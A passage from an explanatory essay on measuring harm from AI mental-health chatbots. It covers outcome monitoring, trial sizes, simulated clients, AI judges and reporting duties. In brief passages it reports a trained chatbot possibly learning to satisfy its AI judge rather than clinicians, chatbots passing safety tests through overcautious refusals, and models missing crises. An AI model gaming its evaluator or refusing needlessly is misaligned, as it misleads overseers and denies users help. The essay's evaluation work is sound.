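Therapists also miss deterioration that has already begun. Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems*, cite research in which therapists did not always notice even a marked increase in symptoms. *Do we know when our clients get worse* notes that therapists often answer doubts about whether they notice this with "I know when my clients are worse".

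Therapists also don't seem to know which problems they treat well. *Therapist Perceptions of Their Own Measurement-Based, Problem-Specific Effectiveness* (Constantino, Boswell and colleagues, 2023) compared 50 therapists' views of their own results with the records of 1,363 past clients. On 11 of 12 problems, therapists did no better than chance at judging whether they were effective, average or ineffective. On suicidality, 82% overestimated their effectiveness and none underestimated it. They beat chance only on psychosis, where most had average results and said so, but only one of the six ineffective therapists recognised it.

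The 82% figure probably overstates the therapists' overconfidence. It counts those who called themselves "usually effective" as claiming to beat expectations, but a therapist can usually be effective and still get only the expected results. This doesn't explain why the therapists' self-ratings were unrelated to their records, though a study of 50 therapists could have missed a modest ability to judge their own effectiveness. Developers who read a sample of their chatbot's conversations and find nothing alarming may be making the same mistake as these therapists.

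### Routine outcome monitoring

Psychotherapy's main response to this problem is routine outcome monitoring, which replaces the therapist's impression with regular measurement. Lambert (2015) describes one of the most widely used systems, which he and his colleagues began developing in 1992.

1. The client fills in a short questionnaire before each session. Lambert's takes about five minutes.
2. Software compares the score with an expected course, which comes from the records of earlier clients who started out similarly.
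3. If the client is doing much worse than expected, the software marks the case as "not on track" and alerts the therapist at once.
4. In some systems, the client then answers further questions, for example about motivation and the alliance, and the therapist gets suggestions that fit the answers.
5. The therapist decides what to change, and later scores show whether the client is getting back on course.

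*Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), the most comprehensive meta-analysis of progress monitoring, pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients. It found that monitoring improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations. About 20.9% of patients dropped out with monitoring and 24.5% without. Deterioration rates were 4.6% with monitoring and 5.4% without, but this difference was not statistically significant. A trial would need about 11,600 people per group to detect it reliably, so it isn't surprising that 26 studies didn't settle whether monitoring reduces deterioration.

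Other meta-analyses differ on how much monitoring helps. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* lists eleven, with estimates for clients who were not on track ranging from 0.17 to 0.53.

De Jong and colleagues found that, among clients who were not on track, showing therapists the raw scores had almost no effect (0.04), and adding an expected course had little (0.12). Adding the further questions and suggestions raised the effect to 0.36. So measurement helps mainly when it leads someone to do something different. An AI helper could easily give its users a weekly questionnaire, but its makers would also have to decide who receives the alarm and what that person or system should do.

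The effect was also larger when researchers measured the outcome with the questionnaire therapists were monitoring (0.19) than when they used a separate one (0.08). Therapists may have concentrated on the topics in the questionnaire, or clients may have learned to answer it differently. An AI company that trains its model to improve users' scores on one questionnaire should therefore use a different one to check whether users are better.

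Alarms of this kind are much less useful for rare harms. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of the clients who will get worse and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. If 5% of clients will get worse, about one alarm in six is correct. If the harm affects one client in 1,000, only about one alarm in 250 is correct, and whoever receives the alarms will soon stop taking them seriously.

### Trials that count people who get worse

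Trials of AI helpers should report how many people reliably deteriorated in each group. Researchers should choose the threshold for deterioration in advance and include the scores of people who stopped using the chatbot.

A trial that finds no significant difference in deterioration is not enough to show that a chatbot is safe. Suppose 5% of people deteriorate with or without the chatbot. To rule out an increase of two percentage points, a trial would need about 1,900 people per group. Developers could combine several smaller trials to reach that number if they all measured deterioration the same way and tested the same version of the chatbot.

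Trials should also report results separately for people with mild and severe problems, since the therapist effect was largest among the most distressed clients. Age can matter too. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps people rethink negative thoughts, which its developers tested with 15,531 visitors to a mental health charity's website. Most users reported benefits, but the tool helped adolescents aged 13 to 17 less. When the developers gave adolescents simpler, more casual wording, the tool helped them more and did not become less helpful to others.

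### Simulated clients

No trial will include thousands of people in a suicidal crisis, so evaluators also need simulated clients. Simulation lets them concentrate on the situations where failure would do the most damage. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with suicidal users, they need about 300 conversations with those users without a failure. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so a random sample would have to cover about 200,000 users to include 300 who show those signs.

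Researchers seldom test mental health tools this thoroughly. Arnaout and colleagues reviewed 135 papers on AI and mental health from computational linguistics. Half relied only on technical measures, such as how closely a program's output matched a reference text, and just over half had no human evaluation. Of the 60 papers they classified by stage, 68% were exploratory and the rest had reached expert or user studies. None had progressed to studying a tool's long-term effects and failures in regular use.

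*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test. One language model plays a client with a particular history and set of beliefs, and the chatbot under test plays a CBT therapist. Each writes five messages. Another model, the AI judge, then rates the chatbot on 11 CBT skills and checks for four safety failures: giving medical advice, or failing to address a crisis, abuse or severe trouble with daily life. The test doesn't check for dependence, sycophancy or encouragement of delusions.

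Ten-message test conversations are also too short. If a chatbot goes badly wrong in one reply out of 1,000, the error will appear in only about one in 200 conversations with five replies each. The average Therabot user sent 260 messages in the first trial. Over 260 replies, a chatbot with that error rate would go badly wrong with about 23% of users, or more if it got worse as conversations lengthened. Tests therefore need to include some conversations of hundreds of messages, preferably with breaks that represent days or weeks.

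### Whether AI judges agree with clinicians

AI judges agree with clinicians on ratings of therapy skills about as well as clinicians agree with each other. Two CBT practitioners rated the TherapyGym conversations, and their scores correlated at 0.58 on average. The best AI judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.56. The judge was also tested on human therapy sessions, 110 of which other researchers had labelled high in quality and 23 low. In a pair with one session from each group, it would score the high-quality session higher 93% of the time. Adding CBT jargon to a chatbot's replies did not raise the chatbot's scores.

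The judge was less dependable on safety. It caught about 90% of the failures that practitioners had marked, but its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 0.55. These averages imply that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Such a judge can help choose which conversations clinicians read, but the share of conversations it flags shouldn't be used as a failure rate.

AI judges also differ in how they use the scale. Three models scored the same 30 conversations with an untrained chatbot, and their averages ran from 0.19 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. All three gave higher scores to a version the researchers had trained to do better CBT. AI judges can therefore help to rank systems, but whether a system passed a rule such as "release anything above 0.5" would depend on the choice of judge.

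In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges and simulated patients against psychiatrists. The task was a first interview, in which a clinician takes a history and suggests a diagnosis, so the results may not carry over fully to emotional support. Psychiatrists played the patient in 60 scenarios, doing each with both an ordinary Gemini model and a version trained on simulated patients. Other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers then repeated the scenarios with simulated patients and an AI judge.

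| What changed | Correlation of one model's scores across scenarios | Correlation of the gap between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge instead of psychiatrists, same transcripts | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Simulated patients instead of human ones, same AI judge | 0.43 to 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.21 to 0.35 | 0.09 |

The trained model did better overall by every method. But tests with simulated patients exaggerated its lead, which was 0.34, compared with 0.21 with human patients. They also gave almost no indication of which scenarios had the largest leads, and chance could explain the two lowest correlations in the table. The trained model's interviews with psychiatrists had a median length of 60 turns, compared with 16 with simulated patients, so the simulation was probably too easy.

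This is a serious limitation for tests of rare harm, which need to show which people a system fails. A bad reply to a simulated client is good reason to look for the same failure with real users, but finding no failures in simulation is only weak evidence of safety. Even the psychiatrists were acting, and no real patient took part. Arnaout and colleagues also consider simulated patients and AI judges useful in early research but no substitute for real-world testing.

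### Separate scores for separate harms

TherapyGym also shows the risk of combining skill and safety in one number. The researchers trained a small model to maximise the sum of nine skill scores, each between 0 and 1, minus 0.1 for each safety failure. A one-point improvement on a single skill rated from 0 to 6 therefore more than offsets a failure to address a crisis. The formula worked reasonably well for training, but it would be a dangerous basis for deciding whether to release a chatbot.

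Practitioners found that the average rate of the four failures fell from 38% to 20% after training. The average doesn't show that failures to address abuse stayed at 20%, while failures to address a crisis fell from 50% to 20%. By the AI judge's ratings, the average failure rate was 43% when the researchers left the safety penalty out of training and 13% when they included it, so training a model only to be a better CBT therapist evidently did not make it safe.

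Before training, the practitioners and the AI judge both put the figure at 38%. After training, the judge put it at 13% and the practitioners at 20%. The model may have learned to satisfy the judge in ways that did not satisfy the practitioners. The gap could also be due to chance, since there were only 20 conversations from each version.

Schmidgall and colleagues reported several safety scores separately for 256 simulated cases designed to provoke failures. The trained model recommended an unsafe treatment in 0.8% of them and missed a warning sign of acute harm in 6.2%. In 12.9%, it failed to direct someone in a life-threatening crisis to urgent care, often because the patient had hidden the crisis behind an ordinary complaint. A filter that blocks harmful text can stop a dangerous recommendation, but it can't add a question the model never asked. Evaluators should therefore count omissions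 as well as harmful replies.

Deterioration, dropout, suicidal behaviour, psychosis and dependence among users each need their own measure. Therapists who had many clients drop out were not generally the ones whose clients got worse, and there is no reason to expect an AI helper's failures to be more closely correlated.

### Comparing versions after release

A comparison with 23,500 people per group becomes realistic once an AI helper has millions of users. Companies often release an update to some users before others. If they choose the first group at random and follow both groups, the comparison works like a trial.

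If users choose their own version, evaluators need to adjust for differences between the users of each version. They could follow the method behind the therapist records that Constantino and colleagues used.

1. Researchers took about 28,000 people in ordinary therapy and built a model that predicted improvement from their severity, background and recent stresses.
2. For each new client, the model gave an expected improvement on each of the 12 problems.
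3. The researchers subtracted this from the client's actual improvement and averaged the differences for each therapist.
4. They rated a therapist effective or ineffective on a problem only if the confidence interval around that average excluded zero.

Besides identifying bad helpers, records like these can help match people with good ones. In a related trial, the researchers assigned 99 clients to therapists with a good record on the client's main problem and 119 in the usual way. The first group improved by 0.75 standard deviations more than the second. This is one trial, but it suggests that services could also use AI systems' records to direct people to a system that handles their kind of problem well.

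To build such records, companies could invite a random sample of users to join a panel and answer questionnaires on fixed dates for a year or more, whether or not they keep using the product. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* (Machleid, 2026) reviewed studies that tracked people with diagnosed mental disorders this way. Participants completed about 75% of the entries on average. They completed fewer when they had more prompts a day, but longer questionnaires made no difference, so a panel should probably ask more questions less often. A harm that affects one user in 1,000 could still go unseen if it happened mostly to people who stopped answering. An independent body would need to phone some of them or, with their permission, check their health records.

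### Refusals, privacy and the loss of a helper

If evaluators test only for harmful replies, a chatbot can pass by saying very little. A chatbot that answered every sad message with a crisis line number would score very well but help hardly anyone, and overcautious replies can also do harm. Evaluators can reduce this problem by counting unnecessary refusals as failures and by including ordinary sadness and legitimate treatment exercises among the test cases. Trials provide a further check, because people the chatbot turns away remain in its group and count against it if they get worse.

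Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Many people confide in a chatbot because they believe no one else will find out, and some would say less, or nothing, if they knew a company was tracking their mental health. Surveying a panel of volunteers is much less intrusive than having staff read everyone's conversations. But volunteers probably differ from other users, and people with the most to hide are the least likely to join. Companies will therefore miss some rare harms unless they also search conversations for signs of crisis, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is worth the loss of privacy.

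Withdrawing a dangerous version can hurt people too. Suppose a version seriously harms 100 users in every 100,000 and its replacement would harm 50. Switching prevents 50 serious harms, but if 1% of users are distressed by losing a helper they trusted, that is 1,000 people. Most of them will presumably recover, so switching may well be right, but comparing the counts isn't enough to decide. A company can measure the distress by switching randomly chosen users first, and can reduce it by giving notice. There is no time for such an experiment if a version is encouraging people to kill themselves.

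### What companies must report

Legal duties to report harm depend on the product and the place. In the United States, makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. This duty, like the requirement to get clearance, doesn't cover chatbots sold without a medical claim.

The European Union's AI Act covers some general assistants because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. California's law on companion chatbots, as enacted in 2025, requires operators to report annually from July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in danger or because the chatbot has become quicker to refer them. These reporting duties don't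 require a company to find out how many of its users are slowly getting worse.
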